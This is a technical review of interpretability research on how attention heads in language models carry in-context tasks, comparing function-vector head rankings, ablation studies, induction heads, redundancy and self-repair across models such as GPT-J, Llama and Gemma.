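*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (September 2026) ranks heads without patching them. It uses prompts such as "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:", in which the model answers after a colon. For each head, it subtracts the output expected at a colon in ordinary text from the average output on the task:

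$$r_{\ell j} = \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} - \hat a_{\ell j}$$

Here $\hat a_{\ell j}$ is the expected output. The heads with the longest $r_{\ell j}$ rank highest. A head that writes a large vector ranks low if that vector is similar at every colon. The ranking takes only one run of the model per prompt. It never uses the right answer, so it doesn't show whether a head's unusual output helps.

The study compared the top ten heads from each ranking in the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. It tested each set on 120 queries without examples, using words not used to build the vectors. For each set, it tested both the sum of the heads' average outputs, as in the standard recipe, and the sum of the differences $r_{\ell j}$.

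| Accuracy in Gemma 2 2B | Heads in both sets | Indirect-effect heads, outputs | Indirect-effect heads, differences | Mean-field heads, outputs | Mean-field heads, differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 2 of 10 | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| Capital cities | 2–3 of 10 | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Past tenses | 3 of 10 | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Country to language | 2 of 10 | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
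| Country to currency | 2–3 of 10 | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| English to French | 2 of 10 | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |

For opposites and past tenses, two largely different sets of ten heads both work well. For capitals, only the indirect-effect heads work, and for translation the mean-field heads do much better. An experimenter who swept over head counts using only the mean-field ranking would conclude that ten heads can't convey capitals in this model, although another ten reach 91 per cent.

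It is less certain that the two sets work independently. They share two or three heads, which could account for much of the success of both, and the study doesn't test the shared heads alone or either set without them. The sets also lie at different depths, with the indirect-effect heads mostly in layers 12 to 15 and the mean-field heads mostly in layers 6 to 9, so they could be two stages of one process rather than two copies of the same information. The addition study gives clearer evidence that different heads can hold the same information, because each head there worked on its own while the others carried no information about $k$.

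In GPT-J, the two methods agree more. The mean-field ranking picks seven of the ten heads that Todd and colleagues used for opposites, five for capitals and four for past tenses. Both sets reach about 85 per cent on opposites, 76 per cent on capitals and at least 97 per cent on past tenses. The study also tests vectors from ten random heads, a control missing from the earlier work, and these reach at most 1 per cent. The ranking therefore finds heads that work far better than random ones, but more than one set of ten works well.

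In the same study, subtracting the expected output raised the accuracy of the indirect-effect heads in Gemma 2 by 20 points on average, without changing which heads were used. So content unrelated to the task can hold back a vector built from few heads, as it might in Mistral, which may be one reason some vectors need many heads. The subtraction made little difference to the mean-field heads, which did slightly worse with it.

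The layer where the vector is added also matters. When the researchers added each head's vector at its own layer instead of adding the sum at one layer, average accuracy across all the combinations in Gemma 2 rose from 44 to 57 per cent. For currencies, accuracy with the plain outputs of the indirect-effect heads rose from 7 to 53 per cent. The standard recipe can therefore overstate how many heads are needed because of where it adds the vector. But the study compared only sets of ten heads, so it doesn't show whether five would be enough with any of these changes.

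### Using the whole state instead of selected heads

An in-context vector can be built without choosing heads. It is computed from differences in a model's whole state between contrasting examples, such as toxic sentences and their polite versions. The experimenter adds a vector at every layer. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) compares this method with function vectors on the post-trained Llama 2 7B.

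Function vectors did better than in-context vectors on all four word tasks (opposites, synonyms, capital letters and capital cities). In-context vectors did better at making toxic sentences polite and at continuing negative text in a positive tone. On the second of these, the function vector pushed the model in the wrong direction, but in-context vectors were also unreliable, since vectors built from different examples had very different effects.

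The comparison wasn't quite even. Brumley and colleagues searched for the best strength for in-context vectors but left function vectors unscaled, because they thought their strength couldn't be adjusted in the same way. Da Silva and colleagues later multiplied function vectors by up to 64. The lack of tuning makes the function vectors' success on word tasks more impressive and their failure on tone less conclusive. Adding function vectors in the middle of the model, rather than a third of the way up, also improved their results on the two tone tasks.

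Brumley and colleagues found that function vectors worked best on tasks where the top 20 heads had large indirect effects, such as capitals, and worst where those effects were small, such as removing toxicity. They suggest that the first kind of task involves only a few heads and the second involves more. That is plausible, but the correlation is partly due to the method, because a function vector is made from the same head outputs that produce the indirect effects. Small effects in the top 20 also don't rule out a different small set of heads that carries the task. In the addition study, the ten heads with the highest indirect effects reached only 5 per cent, although a much better set was available.

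### Training the vector directly

*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* does without the model's response to examples altogether. The method starts with a vector $\theta$ of adjustable numbers, adds it to the state at one layer, and changes it by gradient descent to minimize

$$-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

where $x$ is a query without examples and $y$ is its correct answer. The model's own weights stay fixed. For opposites, the researchers trained the vector on 240 word pairs and used another 160 to decide when to stop.

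They tested it on seven tasks: opposites, capital cities, capital letters and four kinds of text classification. In Llama 3.1 8B, with the vector at the middle layer, the average accuracies were:

| Method | Average accuracy on seven tasks |
|---|---|
| Eight examples in the prompt | just under 80% |
| Trained vector | 83.5% |
| Task vector from the whole state | 37.8% |
| Function vector from 100 heads | 37.3% |

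The trained vector also did better at every other layer. The function vector was a plain sum of head outputs, so trying different strengths might have narrowed the gap, though probably not closed it. When the researchers moved the vectors from the last token of the query to the fourth, the trained vector still reached 78 per cent, while both extracted vectors fell below 3 per cent.

So a single vector at one layer can make this model do these tasks. If a function vector fails on one of them, the likely cause is what the vector contains rather than a general limit on what one vector can do. This helps in interpreting the many failures Da Silva and colleagues found, although their models and tasks were mostly different.

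A trained vector doesn't show how many heads the model uses to learn a task from examples, because no heads produced it. It may not contain the same information as the heads' output either. Training on hundreds of labelled queries is a small form of fine-tuning, and the study compares it with other fine-tuning methods. One of its results suggests that the vectors partly encode the possible answers. A vector was trained on SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another and answers "true", "maybe" or "false". When tested on six other tasks, it scored almost zero on five and 46 per cent on RTE, a similar task whose answers are "true" and "false". Guessing between two answers would give about the same score, so the vector seems to have conveyed the possible answers but not how to choose between them.

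The study does select heads at a later step, to examine how the model uses the trained vector. It scores each head after the layer where the vector is injected, multiplying the size of the head's output by how sensitive the right answer's probability is to that output. In all eight models tested, setting the top 10 per cent of these heads to zero lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number at random. These top heads are most common just after the injection layer, and they attend more than other heads to the last few tokens, where the vector is.

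A function-vector head writes information about the task at the last token, while a key head reads it from there and helps turn it into an answer. A model could need a few heads to write the information and many more to use it, or the reverse. The study doesn't settle how many heads are needed to use the vector either, because the researchers fixed the share at 10 per cent in advance.

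## Does the model fail when these heads are removed?

A function vector can make a model give opposites without examples, but this doesn't show whether the model needs particular heads to learn the task from examples. To test that, an experimenter keeps the examples in the prompt, removes the heads and measures how far accuracy falls. Yin and Steinhardt did this for function-vector heads and induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

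### Removing heads from twelve models

Yin and Steinhardt ranked heads by their average indirect effect on 26 tasks. They then removed the top 1 to 20 per cent of heads, which is between 10 and about 205 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia 6.9B. They measured the damage on 19 other tasks, so the ranking could not simply reflect the tasks in the test. Each task had 100 prompts, with ten examples in each prompt. They did the same with a ranking of induction heads, and removed equal numbers of random heads as a control.

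To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average over their task prompts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output on a prompt $p$ into two parts to explain what this does:

$$a_{\ell j}(p) = \mu_{\ell j} + \delta_{\ell j}(p)$$

Here $\mu_{\ell j}$ is the head's average over some reference set of prompts and $\delta_{\ell j}(p)$ is the part that varies. Setting the output to zero removes both, while replacing it with the average removes only $\delta_{\ell j}(p)$. If the reference set covers many tasks, $\mu_{\ell j}$ still contains whatever those tasks have in common, such as the layout of the prompt, so the model loses only what the head contributed about this task and this query. That makes averaging the better test of the localization hypothesis. Yin and Steinhardt's conclusions also held when they replaced the output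 with zeros or with the output of another randomly chosen head.

In all 12 models, removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the gap was wider in larger models. Removing induction heads still lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, but that difference nearly disappeared as more heads were removed.

This convergence occurs because a large removal of "induction heads" also removes many function-vector heads. Function-vector heads are rarely at the very top of the induction ranking, but in most of the models they are at around its 90th to 95th percentile. Removing the top 7 per cent of heads, for example, is enough to include one at the 93rd percentile.

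Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment with a control they call exclusion. When they removed induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2 per cent by indirect effect, and when they removed function-vector heads, they skipped the top 2 per cent of induction heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as much damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

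Removing function-vector heads did a lot of harm even though the induction heads were protected, so induction heads are not an adequate substitute for function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads did little harm, but this doesn't show that induction heads contribute nothing, because the protected function-vector heads may have compensated for their loss.

The exclusion test also provides some of the better evidence for localization. Because the two rankings are correlated, removing the fifth of heads with the highest induction scores must also remove many heads with fairly high indirect effects. Yet in a 1,024-head model, keeping the top 20 or so heads in the function-vector ranking limited the damage to roughly that of a random removal. This doesn't show that those 20 heads are sufficient on their own, since about 80 per cent of the model's heads were still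 in place.

### Why earlier studies credited induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt think the main reason for the disagreement is that Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On this measure, the result reverses in models with more than 345 million parameters, where removing induction heads does more harm than removing function-vector heads, although the difference shrinks as models get larger.

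Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the removals with exclusion on models of up to 3 billion parameters and measured the damage at each position in a text. After the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads hurt early predictions more than removing induction heads did. That damage then largely levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position.

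A measure that subtracts the loss at one position from the loss at another misses damage that is the same at both. In the invented example below, a higher loss means worse prediction.

| Loss (invented) | 50th token | 500th token | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.00 | 2.60 | 0.40 |
| Function-vector heads removed | 3.20 | 2.80 | 0.40 |
| Induction heads removed | 3.05 | 2.80 | 0.25 |

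Both removals leave the model equally bad at predicting the 500th token, but only the second changes the difference in the last column. Someone who looked only at that column would conclude that function-vector heads don't matter.

Another reason is that much of the early work used small models. In the smallest model Yin and Steinhardt tested, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind of head had a similar effect on accuracy with examples.

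Neither reason applies to *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024), which measured accuracy directly on Llama 3 8B and the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2. In one task, the examples label letter sequences such as "X H X H" as "Foo" and random sequences as "Bar". In another, "grape shark" is "Foo" because it pairs a fruit with an animal, while "couch soldier" is "Bar". The researchers replaced the outputs of the top induction heads with averages taken from ordinary text, then compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from replacing random heads in the same layers.

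| Accuracy with ten examples | Intact | 1% induction | 1% random | 3% induction | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, repeated letters | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2 20B, repeated letters | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2 20B, word pairs | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

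Removing these heads, about 31 of the 1,024 in Llama 3 8B, lowers the model's accuracy at recognizing repeated letters from examples to nearly 50 per cent, which is what guessing gives on these tasks. Removing the same number of heads at random lowers it by about 12 points. InternLM2 loses much less accuracy than Llama 3 8B when these heads are removed.

Crosbie and Shutova did not control for the overlap with function-vector heads, so some of the damage may come from heads that belong to both groups. In a more targeted test, they left the heads in place but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. With 1 per cent of heads, this did about as much damage as removing them, which confirms that the heads' contribution depends on attending to those tokens. But in the letter tasks, the blocked tokens were the example labels, line breaks and colons.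 Function-vector heads also attend to the example answers, so blocking that attention would disable heads of either kind.

The tasks may explain the rest of the disagreement. "Foo" and "Bar" are arbitrary labels that appear in the prompt, so a head that copies the label from a similar example gives the model the right answer. Copying doesn't work when the task is to give a word's opposite, such as "short" for "tall". The model can copy the answer in some of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, but not in many others, such as translation.

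More recent experiments suggest that induction heads also matter, and more in some models than in others. Kapl and colleagues trained three 3-billion-parameter models, one in the standard way and two with layers that reuse one another's computations. In all three, removing function-vector heads lowered scores on tasks with examples more than removing induction heads did. But the two models with reused layers depended on their induction heads more than the standard model did, even after exclusion. Each model was trained only once, so part of the difference between them could be chance.

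### What does the model lose?

A fall in accuracy doesn't show what kind of mistakes the model makes. Without the relevant heads, the model might answer "France →" with the wrong city or with something that isn't a city.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, separated the two kinds of failure on seven text classification tasks. They ranked heads by their effect on the labels. "Task-recognition" heads write vectors that point towards the whole set of labels, such as "positive" and "negative", while "task-learning" heads favour the right label over the wrong ones. They then removed the top 3 per cent of each kind from Llama 3 8B and measured how often the model still answered with one of the labels.

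Before any heads were removed, nearly all the model's answers were labels. Removing the task-recognition heads cut that share to about 20 per cent, and accuracy collapsed too. Removing the task-learning heads reduced accuracy by about 30 per cent, but the share of answers that were labels by only about 10 per cent. Removing the top induction heads had much the same effect as removing the task-recognition heads. The researchers also ran the experiment on other models, including some with more than 30 billion parameters.

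This result follows partly from how the researchers chose the heads. They selected task-recognition heads because their outputs point towards the label words, so it is unsurprising that the model produces those words less often without them. When the researchers replaced the labels in the examples with arbitrary ones, such as "0" for "negative" and "1" for "positive", removing the same heads had little effect, so the model must have been able to recognize the new labels without them. The results therefore support only the narrower claim that these heads are necessary for recognizing a particular set of labels, rather than the task itself.

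Ranking heads by indirect effect, as the function-vector method does, may undervalue heads that only convey the possible answers. Removing such a head could still seriously hurt performance, because in the full prompt the model may depend on it to answer with a label at all. The heads whose removal hurts most therefore need not be the ones with the highest indirect effects.

### Two heads, four patterns

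Whether removing a head reveals its contribution depends on what the other heads do. Suppose a model given examples in its prompt names the correct opposite for 90 per cent of words, but for only 20 per cent when the experimenter removes both heads A and B. Its accuracy after losing just one of them depends on how the two work together.

| Accuracy (invented) | Intact | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
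|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B carry copies | 90% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| B becomes active only without A | 90% | 75% | 90% | 20% |
| A and B contribute separately | 90% | 55% | 55% | 20% |
| B passes on what A supplies | 90% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the drops from removing each head and $D_{AB}$ is the drop from removing both, the interaction between them is

$$I = D_{AB} - (D_A + D_B)$$

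In the example, $I$ is 70 points when the heads carry copies, 55 when B is a backup, 0 when they contribute separately and −70 when one depends on the other. A positive value means each head makes the other seem less important than it is. When the value is negative, adding the separate drops counts the same loss twice.

Models differ in how often removing a single head is enough to change their answer. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images, and the heads that push them to answer from prior knowledge when an image contradicts it. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 heads changed the answer on many examples, but for 85.5 per cent of those, removing any single head would not have changed it. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3 per cent, and one head accounted for 60 per cent of the group's effect. Testing heads one at a time would therefore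 miss most of the mechanism in Qwen-VL but find a good part of it in PaliGemma.

The 21 heads in Qwen-VL don't necessarily carry copies of the same information. Removing single heads still weakened the model's preference for its answer, but not enough to change the answer. An answer changes only when the preference crosses a threshold, so heads that each contribute a little can look redundant if we count only right and wrong answers. Measuring the answer's probability would distinguish a head that adds a little from one that another head can fully replace.

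*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. It separately measures the effects of removing the five strongest induction heads, the other heads in their larger community, and the whole community. In the four models where the five heads matter on their own, the first two effects add up to much more than the third. This negative interaction is what one would expect if the five heads and the others needed each other to function.

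There is some direct evidence that the heads that recognize patterns in examples are redundant. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that removing one induction head from Llama 3.1 8B has very little effect on its ability to detect a pattern, while removing more than three effectively disables it. A search that removed one head at a time would have found nothing, even though only a few heads matter.

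Yin and Steinhardt avoid much of this problem by removing heads in groups. If two function-vector heads carry the same information and both rank in the top 2 per cent, the experiment removes both. A copy in a lower-ranked head would survive and reduce the damage. If the group includes heads that work against the others, removing them could also offset some of the damage.

### When later heads compensate

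In the table's second row, B starts to contribute only after the experimenter removes A, as the backup heads did for the sentences about John and Mary. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) looked for similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using prompts whose answer is a fact, such as which sport a person plays.

One study compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's answer. The total effect is how much that score falls when the experimenter replaces the layer's output and runs the later layers on the result. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer can also disrupt the later ones that use its output.

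This happened because later layers changed. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. With invented numbers, if layer 18 normally added 2.0 to the score and replacing its output made layer 20 add an extra 1.2, the score would fall by only 0.8, and the experimenter would underestimate layer 18's contribution by more than half. The compensation was usually partial, so the score still fell on average.

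Models often compensate for removed heads outside factual prompts too. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) removes one head at a time from Pythia 1B while the model reads a million tokens of its training data, and finds that for many heads in the later layers, the model partly makes up for the loss. The effect appears in models of different sizes and families, but varies in strength.

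A smaller drop doesn't always mean that another head has a copy of the missing information. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines the heads that copy the right name in the John and Mary sentences. Some later heads, which it calls negative heads, normally lower the probability of a name that earlier heads have copied. When the copying heads are removed, the negative heads have less to suppress, so the probability of the right name falls less than it otherwise would. This accounts for 39 per cent of the compensation. A negative head doesn't need information about which name is right to have this effect. Backup heads compensate differently, by starting to promote the right name.

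These studies concern facts, names and ordinary text. The most direct example for a task learned in context comes from a forum post, *Redundant Attention Heads in Large Language Models For In Context Learning*. Its author gave Llama 3 8B pairs of numbers that follow the rule $y = 2x + 3$, such as (28, 59) and (13, 29). They then copied the residual stream from this run into a run without examples, one layer at a time, to find the first layer where copying made the second run follow the rule. This was initially layer 12.

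Next, the author removed every head in layers 10 and 11 from the run with examples. The model still gave much the same answer, but copying its state didn't work until just before layer 14, and heads in layer 13 had become very active. When the author removed all the heads in layer 13, copying didn't work until layer 16, and heads in layer 15 became very active. The model still answered correctly after the author removed the heads in layer 15. If the removals were cumulative, as the post suggests, the model had lost 128 of its 1,024 heads, including all those in the layers where the task first seemed to form.

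However, the post describes only one rule and reports no accuracy over a set of prompts. Some of its "backup" heads in layers 13 and 15 may also be part of the mechanism that the intact model uses, because Hu and colleagues found that the heads carrying the number to add were in the same two layers of this model's post-trained version. For addition, compensation was also far from complete, since removing the number from three heads roughly halved the model's accuracy.

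### How much of the model can go?

An experimenter can also remove the least important heads first. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) does this with OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter model, on 14 tasks. Removing about 70 per cent of the model's attention heads, or about 20 per cent of its MLPs, caused little loss of accuracy.

The result shows that the model needs at most about 30 per cent of its heads, provided they stay in their usual places and the MLPs remain intact. That is far more than the 2 per cent in a typical function vector, but a function vector only has to indicate the task, while the remaining heads have to do everything the tasks require of attention, including reading the query and keeping track of the text. Fewer heads might be enough, since removing them in a different order might have allowed more to go. OPT-66B is also an old model. The study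 suggests that large models of its generation may have had too little training for in-context learning, in which case later models might need a larger share of their heads.

### From a drop in accuracy to a small set of heads

Suppose removing ten particular heads makes a model fail at a task, while removing ten random heads has almost no effect. This result is possible even if a hundred heads carry the task, so it doesn't show that the ten carry it alone.

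Suppose a model gives the right answer when the total push towards it is at least 1, and 100 of its 1,024 heads each contribute 0.011, for a total of 1.1. Removing the ten highest-ranked heads reduces the total to 0.99, and the model fails. Removing ten heads chosen at random from the whole model takes out about one of the hundred, which leaves a total of about 1.09, and the model succeeds. Removing any other ten of the hundred would also make the model fail, so the experiment can make a task carried by a hundred heads look as if it is carried by ten.

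The missing control is to remove groups of the same size from further down the ranking. If removing heads 11 to 20 lowers accuracy as much as removing the top ten, and so does removing heads 21 to 30, the top ten aren't special. If the effect shrinks quickly down the ranking, the case for a small set is much stronger. If the model does no better without the top ten than it would without examples, the remaining heads can't convey the task by themselves, but if it keeps half its accuracy, they evidently convey a good deal.

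A few heads can be critical to a capability. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, setting five selected heads of Llama 3.1 8B to zero lowered performance on school maths problems by about 41 per cent on average and on arithmetic by about 60 per cent. Using averages instead of zeros gave similar drops of about 36 and 55 per cent. Removing five random heads lowered performance on the maths problems by about 6 per cent and barely affected arithmetic. However, the model may need the selected heads to calculate rather than to identify which task the examples show.

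Random controls are especially important in models that are easily disrupted by removing heads. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) removes between 8 and 64 heads that seem to play particular roles in logic problems. In Qwen 3 models, this lowers accuracy much more than removing the same number of heads without such roles. In a Mistral model, removing either set lowers accuracy sharply. This matters when comparing GPT-J with Mistral, because a failure after removing the 128 heads in Mistral's function vector for capital cities would, on its own, be weak evidence that those heads carry the task.

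### Removing heads and adding their outputs

Removing heads and steering with them can give conflicting results. Yin and Steinhardt built function vectors from the top 2 per cent of heads in their models and added them to prompts with shuffled labels. The vectors recovered most of the accuracy the models had with correct examples, except in Pythia 2.8B. But removing function-vector heads hurt performance in every model, including that one. If they had tested only the vectors, they might have concluded that Pythia 2.8B has no small set of heads for these tasks. For the same reason, the vectors that failed for Da Silva and colleagues may not mean that such heads are missing.

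One cause is averaging. Yang and colleagues' task-learning heads attend mostly to the query, such as the review the model has to classify, and their output depends on it. To build a vector, the researchers added up the heads' outputs over many prompts, which probably cancels much of what is specific to each one. The vector from task-learning heads barely improved classification when the prompt had no examples, though removing those heads clearly lowered accuracy. The vector from task-recognition heads, which convey what all the prompts share, worked much better. But the task-learning vector did best when the model had to write a positive or negative film review.

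The final stage of the forum post's experiment may be another case. After layer 15 was removed, the model still answered correctly, but there was no longer any layer whose state, when copied into the second run, made that run apply the rule to its own number. Instead, the copied state made it repeat the first run's answer almost exactly. The author guesses that the model had by then combined the rule with the number in the query. If so, the model still used the task information, but never in a form that an experimenter could move to another prompt.

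Removing heads can also reveal ones that a function vector leaves out because they act before the last token. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* identifies heads that help a model work out which of several hidden patterns a sequence follows. Setting their outputs to zero sharply lowered the model's accuracy and made the induction heads worse at attending to the right tokens. Removing the same number of other heads did much less harm. The induction heads in these models therefore depend on information from other heads.

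An experiment can miss heads the model needs if it removes them at only some positions in the prompt. In tests where the prompt included examples, Kapl and colleagues replaced each head's output only at the last token of the prompt and at the tokens the model then generated. A head that links "big" to "small" inside the first example would have kept working, even if it was on the list of heads to remove. Replacing its output at every position would test whether the model needs it, but a fall in accuracy would not show whether the head identifies the task or prepares information for the heads that do.

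## Do different tasks and prompts use the same heads?

Todd and colleagues (2023) concluded that "a small fixed set of attention heads" yields function vectors for a range of tasks. But their method averages each head's effect over all the tasks before ranking the heads, so it would have produced a single list even if each task had its own heads.

### What an average over tasks can hide

An experimenter can rank the heads by their effect on each task separately instead of averaging the effects. In the invented example below, heads A and B help a little with every task, while C and D each help with one.

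| Indirect effect (invented) | Opposites | Capitals | Past tenses | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.040 |
| Head B | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.030 |
| Head C | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Head D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.020 |

When heads are ranked by their average effect across tasks, the top two are A and B. The vector for capitals built from those two heads omits C, even though C has a larger effect on capitals than A and B combined. A ranking based on capitals alone would put C first.

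The problem grows with the number of tasks. The GPT-J ranking used each head's average effect over 18 tasks, so a head with an effect of 0.10 on one task and none on the others would score 0.0056, about a tenth of the top head's score.

Ranking each task separately leaves 25 shuffled prompts per head instead of 450, so two tasks that depend on the same heads could get different lists by chance.

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) ranks heads separately for each task in models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, but it fixes the number of heads for each model in advance. That number ranges from 16 in the four-billion-parameter models to 80 in the largest Gemma, roughly in line with the 2023 choices, so the paper doesn't show whether fewer heads would be enough for a given task. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*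 maps head effects averaged over tasks, so the map can't show whether negation uses different heads from other tasks.

### The maps of GPT-J and Llama 3.1

Da Silva and colleagues mapped every head's indirect effect on each task in two models. In GPT-J, a few heads have strong effects on all the tasks, which agrees with the original study. In Llama 3.1 8B, the heads with strong effects differ from task to task. They think this reflects the uneven steering results across their models.

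They describe the maps in words and don't report how many heads any two tasks share. A count would be easy to compare with chance. Two random lists of $k$ heads from a model with $N$ heads would share $k^2/N$ heads on average. For lists of 20 in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, that is about 0.4. An overlap of five heads would look small on a map but would be more than ten times what is expected by chance.

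Noise could also explain some of the variation in Llama. If its heads have smaller effects than GPT-J's, chance differences between prompts account for more of the map. To check, an experimenter could split the prompts for capitals in half and make a map from each half. If those two maps differ as much as the maps for capitals and opposites do, the difference between the tasks may be mostly noise.

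Other evidence suggests that tasks share at least some heads in many models. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads they had ranked highest, performance on tasks not used in the ranking fell far more than when they removed random heads. This would not have happened if the tasks shared no heads. But their results are averages over tasks, so some heads could still matter to only one task.

#### Adding and subtracting tasks

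An experiment by Todd and colleagues suggests how a common set of heads could serve different tasks. They gave GPT-J lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France" and built function vectors for three tasks: repeat the first item, repeat the last item, and name the capital of the first. They then calculated a vector for a fourth task, naming the capital of the last item:

$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{first capital}} + v_{\text{last copy}} - v_{\text{first copy}}$$

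Subtracting "repeat the first item" from "name the capital of the first item" should leave something like "name the capital instead", which can be added to "repeat the last item".

| Accuracy in GPT-J | Ten examples | Vector from the task's own prompts | Calculated vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the last country | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Last word with a capital letter | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Past tense of the last verb | 89% | 18% | 29% |
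| Opposite of the last word | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| French for the last word | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The table shows five of the eight tasks tested. The calculated vector did better than the extracted one on all eight except translation, and it beat the full prompt on three.

All these vectors come from the same ten heads. When the vector arithmetic works, the heads' combined output must contain one part that specifies which item to use and a fairly separate part that specifies what to do with it. Every head could contribute to both parts, or some heads could supply one part and some the other. In the second case, a task that only repeats the last item would not need all ten heads, even though the shared list assigns all ten to it.

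### One head, different messages

Two tasks can use the same head in different ways. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) suggests that the task may change which facts a shared head responds to and how its output affects later parts of the model.

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* reports that head 4 in layer 11 of one model pushes against the correct label on the digit rules, helps with opposites and makes little difference on capitals. When the experimenters shuffled the content the head received from each position but left its attention unchanged, its push against the correct label weakened. The opposition therefore depends on the content the head receives as well as where it attends.

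Changes in a head's output can be easier to see when the output is turned into words. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) passed the output of single heads directly through the model's output step and looked at the top ten words. For some heads, these words described the task. On prompts about opposites, for example, they included "opposite" and "reverse". The researchers call these lexical task heads and studied them on 17 simple tasks, mainly in the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B.

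Related tasks, such as different kinds of factual question, share many lexical task heads, while unrelated tasks often use separate sets. For example, one head in layer 16 produces words for "cities" when the task is to name a capital and words for "companies" when it is to name a product's maker.

To test whether the heads' outputs matter, the researchers put their averages into bare queries such as "Japan:". Average outputs from prompts about capitals made the model name capitals more often. Those from the same heads on prompts about currencies did not, even though the two tasks share some of these heads. So a shared head's output identifies the task, and we can learn little about what heads contribute from a list of them alone.

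### Recognizing the labels and choosing between them

Tasks might also share heads for only part of the work. In text classification, a model has to identify which labels are allowed and then pick the right one. Yang, Cho and Inoue scored every head on each step.

Their scores use the model's output vectors. Each word $y$ in the vocabulary has a vector $w_y$, and the model scores the word by multiplying this vector with the final state. The vectors of the allowed labels span a small subspace. If $P$ projects onto that subspace and $a$ is a head's output at the last token, the task-recognition score is

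$$\mathrm{TR} = \lVert P a \rVert$$

This is large when much of the output lies in the directions that affect the labels. The task-learning score measures how far the output favours the right label $y^*$ over the others, relative to its size within the subspace:

$$\mathrm{TL} = \frac{\text{average over wrong labels } y' \text{ of } a \cdot (w_{y^*} - w_{y'})}{\lVert P a \rVert}$$

Suppose there are three dimensions and two labels, "positive" with the vector $(1, 0, 0)$ and "negative" with $(0, 1, 0)$, and the right answer is "positive".

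| Head's output (invented) | Part within the label subspace | Recognition score | Learning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3, 3, 1)$ | $(3, 3)$ | 4.24 | 0 |
| $(1, -1, 4)$ | $(1, -1)$ | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| $(0.01, -0.01, 4)$ | $(0.01, -0.01)$ | 0.014 | 1.41 |

The first head raises both labels equally, so it helps the model answer with a label but doesn't help it choose the right one. The second raises "positive" and lowers "negative". The third has the same learning score as the second, although its effect on the labels is a hundred times smaller, because the score is a fraction in which the size of the output cancels out. Some of the high-ranking learning heads may therefore contribute very little, which could be another reason why a vector made from them steered classification so poorly.

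For each of seven datasets, the researchers summed each head's scores over prompts for the first 50 queries and took the top 3 per cent of heads, about 31 in Llama 3 8B. They then compared the lists for all 21 pairs of datasets. Recognition heads overlapped more across datasets than learning heads did, and their full rankings were also more alike. Induction heads were fairly consistent too. This suggests that models use much the same heads to recognize the labels in different tasks, but more specialized heads to choose between those labels.

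Two of the seven datasets involve classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and three involve judging whether one sentence follows from another. This similarity should make both kinds of list look more consistent than they would across unrelated tasks, so the low overlap among learning heads is the more informative result.

In one removal test, the researchers scrambled the letters of the example texts but kept the labels, turning "I like it" into something like "tkl iieI", so the examples no longer showed which label goes with which kind of text. Removing the learning heads lowers accuracy on normal prompts, but it made little difference on these, while removing the recognition heads still lowered accuracy sharply. This result fits the proposed division of labour, and it depends less on how the scores are defined because the test changes the prompt.

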